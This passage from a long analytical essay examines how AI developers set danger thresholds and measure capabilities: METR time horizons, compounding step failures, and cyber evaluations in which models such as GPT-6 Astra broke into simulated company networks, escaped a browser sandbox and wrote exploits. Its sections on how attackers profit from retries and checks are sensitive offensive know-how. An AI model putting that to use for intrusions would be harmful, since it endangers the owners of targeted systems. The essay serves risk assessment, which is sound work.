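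Companies could improve their frameworks considerably by copying one another. A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance. It would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a risk tolerance, because no company does well in that area.

SaferAI is not a neutral judge, since it promotes the kind of risk modelling it rewards and contributed to the framework of G42, which came third. The scores cover what companies wrote, not what they do in private, and Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy before its 2026 rewrite. But the probabilities are missing however the criteria are weighted. Companies can reasonably answer that risk estimates aren't yet reliable enough to base release decisions on. That doesn't explain why they haven't stated an acceptable level of risk and used it to justify their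 capability thresholds, a more modest step that Koessler and colleagues recommend. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had shown in advance that its thresholds and safeguards would together keep the risk within a stated limit.

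## How partial abilities add up to a whole

A developer that watches component skills for early warning needs to know how fast the ability to do the whole task grows once a model is good at the parts. If component skills and whole-task ability rise together, the developer can estimate how far away the danger is. If whole-task ability stays near zero and then jumps, a test of the whole task will give almost no warning until the danger is close.

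### Why steady improvement can look like a jump

If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, completes the task 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes it 90% of the time, so improving each step by nine percentage points raises the success rate on the whole task by more than 55 percentage points.

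Longer tasks exaggerate the effect. Suppose each generation of models makes half as many errors per step as the one before:

| Generation | Success at one step | Success at 10 steps | Success at 100 steps | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 78% | 8% | 27 |
| 4 | 98.75% | 88% | 28% | 55 |
| 5 | 99.375% | 94% | 53% | 111 |

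Success at 100 steps rises smoothly, but an evaluator who ran the long task ten times per model wouldn't see a smooth rise. She would almost certainly see ten failures from each of the first two generations, and quite possibly from the third. Two generations later, about half the runs would succeed.

A test of single steps is close to its ceiling when success at the whole task is changing fastest. Between the fourth and fifth generations, success at the long task nearly doubles, but the single-step score moves by about half a percentage point. An evaluator would need roughly 3,700 questions per model to detect that difference reliably. The whole-task test has the opposite fault, since its score stays at the floor while the steps are still visibly improving.

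Ten-step segments are more useful than either in this example, because their success rate rises from 35% to 94% rather than staying near 0% or 100%. The last column is better still, because it roughly doubles every generation. An evaluator can produce a figure like this by testing a model on tasks of many lengths.

### Retries and errors nobody notices

The table leaves out retries, which people make all the time. If the model gets one retry at each step, it fails a step only when both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. One retry per step therefore raises the success rate from 90% to 99% for each step, and from 35% to 90% for the ten-step task. Restarting the whole task also helps. Five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, give an 88% chance that at least one succeeds.

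However, a retry helps only if someone or something detects the failure. If the model detects only half of its errors, a retry raises the success rate to 94.5% for each step and 57% for the ten-step task. Asking the model to check everything can be worse. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the role of human judgement in autonomous systems, reports that prompting models to reconsider their answers can make correct ones wrong. If a second look fixes half the wrong steps but introduces errors into 5% of the right ones, the success rate per step rises only from 90% to 90.5%. The paper also cites experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely, at least in models that didn't reason at length before answering.

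Repeated attempts also tend to fail on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example from software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed group, its overall success rate was 50%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts per task would solve 97% of the tasks. Five attempts by GPT-5 would solve only about 66%, because more attempts don't help with the third it always fails.

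Other models, like GPT-5, tend to get the same result each time they attempt a given task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of a model's runs on the same task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Evaluators who calculate the benefit of retries from an average success rate, as if runs were independent, will therefore overestimate it, often by a lot.

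### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the best-known measure of how long a task AI models can complete. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, or an expert's estimate where METR has no good measurements. Each model attempts each task several times, and a program scores most of the attempts as a pass or a fail.

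METR fits a curve to the results:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, T50 is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (its 50% time horizon), and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

The horizon measures more than the number of steps, because METR chooses tasks that are hard to split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Horizons are therefore evidence about whole tasks, although the tasks are tidy and have clear instructions, and the people METR times are new to the project.

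The 50% horizon grew from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. By then METR was running out of hard tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In May METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

On November 20 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In 2025 METR estimated that it doubled every seven months.

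The models did worse when a program couldn't check the answer. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Horizons also seem to be much shorter on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google found on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

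### How exact a horizon is

The essay's proposal to halt development at a two-month horizon depends on that figure being fairly exact. If the trend continues, models would reach two months, or about 330 working hours at 40 hours a week, after three more doublings, which would take 11 months.

But the level of a horizon is quite uncertain. METR (2026) fitted other reasonable curves to the same results and got 50% horizons up to 35% lower and 80% horizons up to 100% higher. In one check, METR counted Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change made its results strictly better. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, and fitting those failures gave the standard curve a gentler slope, which moved the 50% point towards longer tasks. Leaving out METR's public tasks lowered the original 50% horizon from about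 12 hours to just over 7.

The estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain too. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a consistent error in these estimates as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. That is reassuring for estimates of how fast AI is improving, but less so for a developer whose threshold is set at a fixed level, because an error in the horizon by a factor of 2.3 moves the date of crossing by more than four months even at the current pace.

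A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody yet knows whether difficulty also levels off among tasks that take weeks. If it does, a model's horizon might rise sharply there after a modest gain in ability.

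### If models fail at a constant rate

Even a perfectly measured 50% horizon would be of limited use to someone who needs a task done reliably. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from one success rate to another. Suppose that a model has the same chance of failing during each minute of human work the task contains. Then its chance of success halves with every additional T50, much as a radioactive substance decays:

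Chance of success = 2^(−t / T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A model with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be 80% reliable on tasks of just under 4 hours and 99% reliable only on tasks of about 10 minutes.

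The rule roughly fit METR's first results. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can ruin the attempt, and that models of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes. A long task of this kind is the chain described at the start of this section, with very small steps.

Even then, the rule slightly overestimated 80% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon instead of a third, and METR's paper found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The newer figures fit the rule less well. On METR's standard curve, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. On the curve METR fitted after removing the failures on easy tasks, the ratio was about a quarter.

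In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible version of the rule to METR's data. It has an extra number, k, which shows whether the risk of failure changes as the task goes on:

Chance of success = 2^(−(t / T50)^k)

A k of 1 gives the constant hazard rate of Ord's original rule, and a k below 1 means the rate falls as a task goes on. Every model had a k significantly below 1, usually around 0.6, and humans had a k of about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this result and gave up the constant rate.

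The change makes models look better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, a model with a k of 0.6 succeeds about 20% of the time, compared with 6% under the constant rate. But if its 50% horizon is 12 hours, its 99% horizon drops from 10 minutes to 37 seconds. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them, partly because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

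### The same step in a longer task

Hamilton's result doesn't show that the risk of failure falls within any one task, so it may not mean that models recover from their mistakes. Suppose a model has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. During the first hour, it fails 28% of its attempts. During the eleventh, it fails only about 7% of those still going, because nearly all the attempts at the harder tasks have already failed. The risk seems to have dropped by three quarters, although it was constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao proved that no curve of the kind that METR and Hamilton fit can rule out a risk that rises during each task.

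Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the failure rate is constant, four one-hour runs are as risky as one four-hour run. The task length at which a model has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row should then be four times shorter than its ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis in which that length was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter. On Zhao's assumptions, this means that risk grows faster than length for tasks of a given type, the reverse of what Hamilton's curves suggest.

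One of those assumptions is that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Component tests also depend on it, since evaluators who test a skill by itself hope the model will still have it in the middle of a longer task. Zhao tested the assumption on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using chains of simple sums in which each answer feeds into the next. The model did 100 different chains eight times each, in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps.

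Qwen got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 runs of the long version. It was failing steps it could do because they were part of a longer chain. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, got the first 48 steps right about 32 percentage points less often when the chain had 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the effect for Qwen and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b.

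If 87% of runs complete 24 steps, multiplication predicts that about 76% should complete 48, but Zhao's figures imply that no more than 22% did. The cyber-range results from *RangeFactory* lacked this comparison between success on a long task and a prediction from success on its parts. Sums are very different from cyberattacks, and both models are small, so the gap may not be the same size in other cases. But multiplying scores from separate tests can clearly give much too high an estimate of what a model can do alone.

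In another of Zhao's experiments, the model did the second half as a fresh task, starting from the correct halfway answer. Its error rate fell back to about its level on short chains. A person who can check the work halfway through can therefore get much more out of the same model.

### Weak links

So far each step has either worked or failed, but economists have also studied steps that can be done well or badly, quickly or slowly. The standard starting point is Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, each worker's step preserves some fraction of the product's potential value, and the fractions multiply. Improving one skill therefore adds the most value for people who are already good at everything else. For example, improving one step from 80% to 90% adds 9% of the potential value if the other steps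 together preserve 90%, but only 3% if they preserve 30%.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, added that people move their time to whatever the machine can't do. Suppose a worker spends an hour on each of ten steps and gets each right 90% of the time, so she gets all ten right 35% of the time. An equally accurate machine then takes over five steps, which gives her two hours for each of the others. If the extra hour halves her error rate, all ten steps come out right 46% of the time. Comparing the machine with the worker on each step would have shown no uplift.

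Gans and Goldfarb also found that automation can come in jumps even while machines improve smoothly, because automating several tasks together may be profitable when automating any one of them alone isn't. In their model, the tasks people still do become more valuable, so measures of job risk that add up the automatable tasks overstate how many workers will be displaced.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti make a related argument about economic growth. If production needs many different tasks and an abundance of one can't make up for a shortage of another, the weakest links hold back the total, however good the machines become at the rest. The harmonic mean is a convenient way to see how much. It describes, for example, one person who has to do every task in turn and can't skip any. If AI makes 90% of the work x times faster and leaves the other 10% as it was:

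Output compared with before = 1 / (0.9 / x + 0.1)

If 90% of the work is done 10 times faster, output rises 5.3-fold. If it is done 100 times faster, output rises 9.2-fold. Even if that 90% becomes free and instant, output can rise only tenfold while the last 10% stays as slow as it was. Automating half of what remains would then double output, to twenty times the original. Under this rule the last few tasks matter a great deal, and a developer that only counted automated tasks would see a rise from 90% to 95% and miss the doubling in output.

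The ceiling depends on how the tasks combine. If output were the ordinary average of the task speeds, so that more of one task could fully replace another, making 90% of the work 100 times faster would raise output about 90-fold. With a geometric mean, where more of one task can only partly replace another, output would rise 63-fold. Real organisations can usually rearrange their work to some extent. If programming takes a research team almost no time but experiments are slow, the team can partly avoid the limit by simulating more and running fewer experiments.

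Even a gain far below tenfold could matter. If the speed of AI research followed the harmonic rule, cutting the time for half of the work to zero would double it. That could meet Anthropic's acceleration test while people still did the other half, long before a model could replace the research staff.

### Attackers need one success

A 35% success rate is enough for an attacker who can try several targets, but a company that needs five sound products in a row would succeed only about 0.5% of the time.

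The usual 50% horizon therefore understates the length of tasks that matter for an attacker who can tolerate failure. If he accepts one success in ten, he could use a model with a 12-hour horizon on tasks of about 40 hours at a constant failure rate, or almost 90 hours on Hamilton's curve. Correlated failures hinder him less than they hinder most people. If a model always fails against one kind of network and always succeeds against another, he can attack the second kind. Correlated failures therefore protect a particular target much better than they protect the public. All this assumes that a failed attempt doesn't alert the other targets.

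Skilled attackers can also check a model's work along the way. A model with a 90% success rate per step would complete a 100-step task alone about once in 38,000 attempts. Suppose instead that an expert inspects the result after every ten steps and has the model redo the block until it is right. If errors are independent, the model will finish the task after an average of about 29 blocks, including repeats, instead of ten. A whole-task test of the model alone would have scored it near zero. For this kind of user, a component trigger is the better choice, provided that it covers the steps the expert can't do.

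A novice can't tell a good block from a bad one, so retries help him much less, and high scores on separate steps are weak evidence that he will finish. The same is true of a model acting alone over a long period, which has to maintain its skills as the task gets longer and notice its own mistakes. Zhao's results suggest that evaluators who rely on component scores in these cases will raise the alarm too early. A whole-task trigger is more accurate here, but success on long tasks can rise from almost zero to 50% within a couple of model generations. The developer therefore needs to set the trigger at a success rate well below 50%, or test shorter segments as well.

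AI research falls somewhere between the two. When a program can check the result, as when a team wants its code to run faster, a lab can try a hundred ideas and keep the one that works, much as the attacker can. When judging the result takes expertise, as with METR's request for new evaluations, the lab still has to pay somebody to read all those ideas. A model that makes the first kind of research almost effortless could leave the second kind limiting overall progress, and only a test that includes choosing what to work on would show whether this had happened.

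## Cybersecurity: do isolated skills predict complete attacks?

Cybersecurity is a good test of this arithmetic because outside evaluators have tested two models on single skills, long simulated operations and an entire company network. The models are GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical. Astra's success rates on single skills were 1 to 15 percentage points higher than Sol's. On the hardest simulated network, Sol failed every time, while Astra succeeded in every run that finished.

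Those results make single skills seem a worse guide to complete attacks than they are, because the tests also differed in difficulty and in which skills they required.

### From one skill to real systems

Irregular gave both models three sets of tasks. Each Atomic Challenge has a single, well-defined objective, such as attacking a simulated network, finding and exploiting a flaw in software, or avoiding detection. CyScenarioBench tests long operations in which the model must also plan, adapt and recover from mistakes. FrontierCyber uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, and Irregular plants no flaws in them.

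The comparison comes from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds some of the counts. Irregular had already published separate results for Sol.

| Test | Measure | Sol, first report | Sol, second report | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single challenges: network attack | Average success | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Single challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | Average success | 91% | 85% | 100% |
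| Single challenges: evasion | Average success | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| All single challenges | Solved at least once | 22 of 22 | – | 20 of 22 |
| Long scenarios | Average success | 28% | 27% | 59% |
| Long scenarios | Solved at least once | 7 of 11 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Real software and hardware | Solved | 19 of 197 | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| The hardest real targets | Solved | – | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

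The two models differ much more clearly on the long scenarios and the real systems than on the single challenges. Astra had more than twice Sol's average success in the scenarios and more than twice as many successes against real systems.

Sol's scores on the single challenges fell by 4 to 6 points between the two reports, although the model was nominally the same. Compared with Sol's first set of scores, Astra scored only 2 points higher on network attacks and 4 points lower on evasion. Sol had solved all 22 single challenges at least once, while Astra solved 20. Both of Astra's failures must have been in evasion, because its success rate in the other two areas was 100%. A developer that counted the single challenges each model could solve would have ranked Astra slightly below Sol.

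FrontierCyber has a different weakness, which is that its difficulty ratings don't yet match what models find hard. Sol solved 14% of the challenges that Irregular rated Easy, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. If the ratings were accurate, both models should have done worst on the Hard challenges. A developer whose threshold referred to "hard" targets would be relying on these ratings. The failures on the seven hardest challenges, which Irregular calls Elite, are also limited evidence. A model able to solve a fifth of all such challenges would have a 21% chance of solving none in a random sample of seven.

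The scenarios are also more realistic than the single challenges because they have more steps, and the real systems are more realistic because they are harder to break into. But a task on a real system may end once the model has broken into one program. In one of Astra's successes, it ran its own code inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which contains such break-ins. With the sandbox on, an attacker would have needed a second exploit to get past it.

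### Two simulated networks

AISI also began with isolated challenges. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute started building its own cyber ranges because public hacking puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented defenders' monitoring.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a weakly defended company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

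Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level isolated challenges. At that success rate, with one independent try at each of the 32 steps, it would have finished about once in 24,000 attempts. But many of the steps were presumably easier, and the model could try again when something failed. Multiplying scores from separate tests would have greatly underestimated the model's success here, whereas it overestimated success on Zhao's chains of sums.

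GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish the range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. The improvement over the earlier version might be luck, because with so few attempts, two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large about 37% of the time.

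The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed, but AISI warned that this didn't show it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first. A whole-task test can't measure a model's skill at later steps if the model fails an early one.

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended defensive practices and, unlike earlier ranges, includes no weak path for the model to find.

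On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results for three models, including a newer version of Astra that OpenAI released in November.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

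The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI said the models had formed hypotheses, run experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could do with these models. The network had no active defenders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and the range can't show whether they would have obtained it by themselves. The small number of runs matters less here than for The Last Ones, because a model with a true success rate below 76% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 11 runs.

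Success on this range went from zero to 100% between one OpenAI model and the next. An evaluator who looked only at success rates would have had no warning from Sol's results and could not have distinguished the two Astra models, although the newer one needed about a third of the time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

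### Why the range changed more than the single skills

Multiplying success rates across steps can explain much of the jump. Suppose an attack requires ten network steps and ten steps of finding and exploiting flaws, all about as difficult as Irregular's single challenges. A model with Sol's success rates, 94% on network steps and 85% on the others, would complete the attack 11% of the time. A model with Astra's 100% rate on both would complete it every time.

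But nobody could have used Astra's scores to forecast how often it would complete Zero Energy. A model with a perfect score on a limited number of attempts might have a true success rate of 97% on each step, which would give it a 54% chance of completing all 20. The forecaster would also have needed to know how many steps the attack required and how hard each was, which is difficult when the designers have not built in a route.

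Evasion doesn't fit this explanation, because Astra's success rate in evasion was only 52%, almost the same as Sol's. If Zero Energy had required even one evasion step that Astra passed 52% of the time, and allowed no second try, Astra's chance of completing all 11 runs would have been about 1 in 1,300. The range must have required either little evasion or only kinds that Astra does reliably. It quite plausibly required little, since the network had no active defenders. Astra may therefore have completed the whole task partly because AISI left out the skill that had improved least.

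Evasion also makes the scenario results harder to interpret. Astra was perfect at two of the three single skills but succeeded in only 59% of its scenario attempts. Combining steps might be a separate skill that Astra still lacks, but one unavoidable evasion step per scenario would lower the average by about that much even if Astra combined the steps perfectly. The scenarios may also contain harder steps than the single challenges do.

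A better comparison would test whether models with the same scores on isolated tasks also do equally well on a range. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* comes close. It compares two open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models released earlier. On 70 isolated tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the older Claude Opus 4.5. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, and overall got only as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the frontier in cybersecurity.

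Both open models therefore did worse on the range than their isolated scores would suggest. This is fairly good evidence that isolated tests leave something out, though AISI considers it weaker than the isolated-task results because AISI has few ranges. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for one step or because it couldn't sustain a plan over many steps. Only the second would mean that integration is a separate skill. If the first is right, a harder or better-chosen component test would have revealed the problem.

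Sol and Astra did differ greatly on harder tests, such as Irregular's real targets and OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems. Sol succeeded on 1 of 22 targets and Astra on 10. Neither test requires an attack on a whole network. A developer using them would have seen a major change in early September, when the results came out, three months before AISI published its Zero Energy results.

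GPT-6 Astra may well have been able to complete Zero Energy when OpenAI released it. The whole-task evidence came later largely because AISI had to build a suitable network and test the model on it. Component tests therefore have the practical advantage of providing evidence sooner, provided that evaluators keep making them harder. The easier single challenges were nearly useless here because Sol had already come close to the maximum in two of the three areas. The harder ones showed that Astra was much more dangerous than Sol, but not whether Astra would complete a particular attack 10% of the time or every time.

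As with *RangeFactory*, isolating the effect of combining the steps would require scores for each step of Zero Energy. Sol might fail because of a single step. Without those scores, the two models' results mix the effects of a longer task, a better-protected target and the absence of defenders.

### Credit for getting partway

Writing an exploit is one step in an attack, but it has several stages of its own, and evaluators have to decide whether to give a model credit for completing only some of them. Two benchmarks from May 2026 handle this differently.

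*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other browsers. Lee and Brumley divided the work into 16 abilities, in five tiers that range from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. A program checks whether the model has demonstrated each one. They argue that evaluators who record only success or failure can't see where models stop or whether the models are getting closer to finishing.

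The eight publicly available models they tested routinely reached the faulty code and often made the program crash, but only GPT-5.5 ever ran code of its choosing, and it did so for just one flaw, using OpenAI's own software tools. Mythos Preview, which was not public, did so for 18 of the 41 flaws. A pass-or-fail test would have given the other seven public models a score of zero, whether they had crashed the program or never reached the faulty code.

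OpenAI follows ExploitBench's scoring. A model gets full credit for a flaw if any of its five attempts succeeds completely. Otherwise, its credit is the share of the 16 abilities it demonstrated across the five attempts. OpenAI then averages the credit over all the flaws.

Very different models can get the same score this way. A model that completes half the exploits and makes no progress on the others gets 50%, and so does a model that demonstrates eight abilities on every flaw but completes no exploits. The first could give a novice a working exploit for half the flaws, while the second would be useful only to someone skilled enough to finish the exploits. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) partly avoids this problem by separately reporting how often models reach either of the top two tiers, because several public models reach the third tier but struggle to go further.

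*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 898 flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux operating system's kernel, and gives no partial credit. A model succeeds only if it runs code it should not be able to run and a second AI system confirms that it did so by exploiting the intended flaw. With standard defences off and a limit of two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120. Turning the defences on reduced these success rates substantially, but not to zero.

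OpenAI used both benchmarks for Astra, although its version of ExploitGym had 869 flaws. It worried that Astra had learned about the older ExploitBench flaws during training, so it also built a new version of ExploitBench with 20 serious flaws disclosed in the summer of 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the scores.

| Test | What earns credit | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Partial progress | 78.5% | 100% |
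| ExploitBench with new flaws | Running code of the model's choosing, as OpenAI describes the result | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Only a completed exploit of the intended flaw | 30.3% | 42.4% |

Sol scored above 75% on the original ExploitBench, and Astra got a perfect score. On ExploitGym, Astra still fails more often than it succeeds. A developer with a danger threshold of 75% would have acted when Sol was tested if it used ExploitBench, but would still not have acted even after testing Astra if it used ExploitGym.

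Scoring explains only part of the difference. Mythos Preview completed exploits for 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench but only 21% of those in ExploitGym, even though ExploitBench left the standard defences on. The benchmarks use different flaws, and ExploitBench gives the model the published fix for each one, a useful clue that ExploitGym normally withholds. A developer therefore can't assume that a percentage from one benchmark will hold on another, even for the same skill, model and kind of software.

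Requiring a model to use the intended flaw also affects what a score means. On one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different old flaw from memory instead. ExploitBench gave it full credit, but ExploitGym's second AI system is meant to reject this sort of shortcut. Rejecting it makes sense if evaluators want to measure how well the model can work on an unfamiliar flaw, but an attacker can use any flaw that gets him in.

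Astra is less likely to have memorized the new flaws, so its much lower score on them supports OpenAI's suspicion that its perfect score on the old set was inflated. Stricter scoring probably explains part of the drop too. But while working on the new set, Astra also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had previously reported. This is stronger evidence of danger than its 100% on the old set, because those two flaws could not have been in its training data.

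### The evidence behind the Critical rating

OpenAI based its rating mainly on evidence about exploits, and under its framework such evidence can be enough even without a complete attack. Besides running benchmarks, OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised but were not allowed to suggest ideas or direct the research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (additional AI agents that could work on parts of the problem).

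After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that compromised the browser and escaped its sandbox. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. Astra took no more than 12 hours to turn limited access to the operating system into full control.

These results are impressive because Astra had to find the flaws as well as exploit them. But the threshold requires exploits of every severity in "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI doesn't say how many that is, though two would be few. Irregular's tests add successes against browsers, phones and databases. One involved a flaw that let someone without an account read and change data in a widely used cloud database. OpenAI has not named its targets because they may still be vulnerable, so outsiders can't easily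 judge how critical or well protected they were.

Irregular also reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to contradict OpenAI's result. The two companies may have tested different software or distinguished "hardened" from "fully hardened" differently. Irregular also kept Astra off the public internet, while OpenAI gave it web access and a large team of subagents.

If the targets were comparable, OpenAI's successes would count for more than Irregular's failures. A working exploit shows that the model can do the task under some conditions, but a failure might only mean the model needed more time or better tools. Irregular's finding still matters for judging whether the model can break into "many" well-protected systems. A model that can break into two of them after long, expensive efforts may be unable to break into most others, and Astra's failures on seven Elite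 challenges are consistent with that.

In September, OpenAI had less evidence that Astra could carry out complete attacks. The model had completed 9 of Irregular's 10 long scenarios at least once, but the threshold refers to new strategies against hardened targets. If OpenAI's framework had required both exploits and complete attacks, the published evidence would have been too weak for a Critical rating. Requiring only one makes sense when the attacker, like the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, can run the rest of the operation.

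AISI's results for Zero Energy supplied the missing type of evidence three months later. Constantin reports that AISI considered them support for OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. The models had only a goal and no human help, and they found routes that the designers hadn't planned, so the attacks plausibly count as new strategies. It is less clear whether the target counts as hardened, because the network had strong security controls but nobody was watching it or trying to remove the intruder. To attack a company with an alert security team, Astra would also need the skill at which Irregular found it no better than Sol.

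## Biology: do test scores predict what novices can do in a laboratory?

AISI could let Astra attempt a complete attack because breaking into a simulated network harms nobody. In biology there is no similarly harmless way to test the whole task, so developers mostly ask models written questions about laboratory work and infer from the answers how much a model would help someone do that work. Two studies published in February 2026 tested that inference by giving novices the leading models of mid-2025. Novices using the models at a computer scored above the average for expert virologists, but in a real laboratory the models made no significant difference to how many novices finished the work.

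### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known set of questions is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). It covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting and leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Of its 279 questions, 172 require the model to interpret an image. Each question describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements about it. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

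Thirty-six virology experts averaged 22.1%. SecureBio measured Astra at 57.8%, the highest score it had seen, as OpenAI reported in September 2026.

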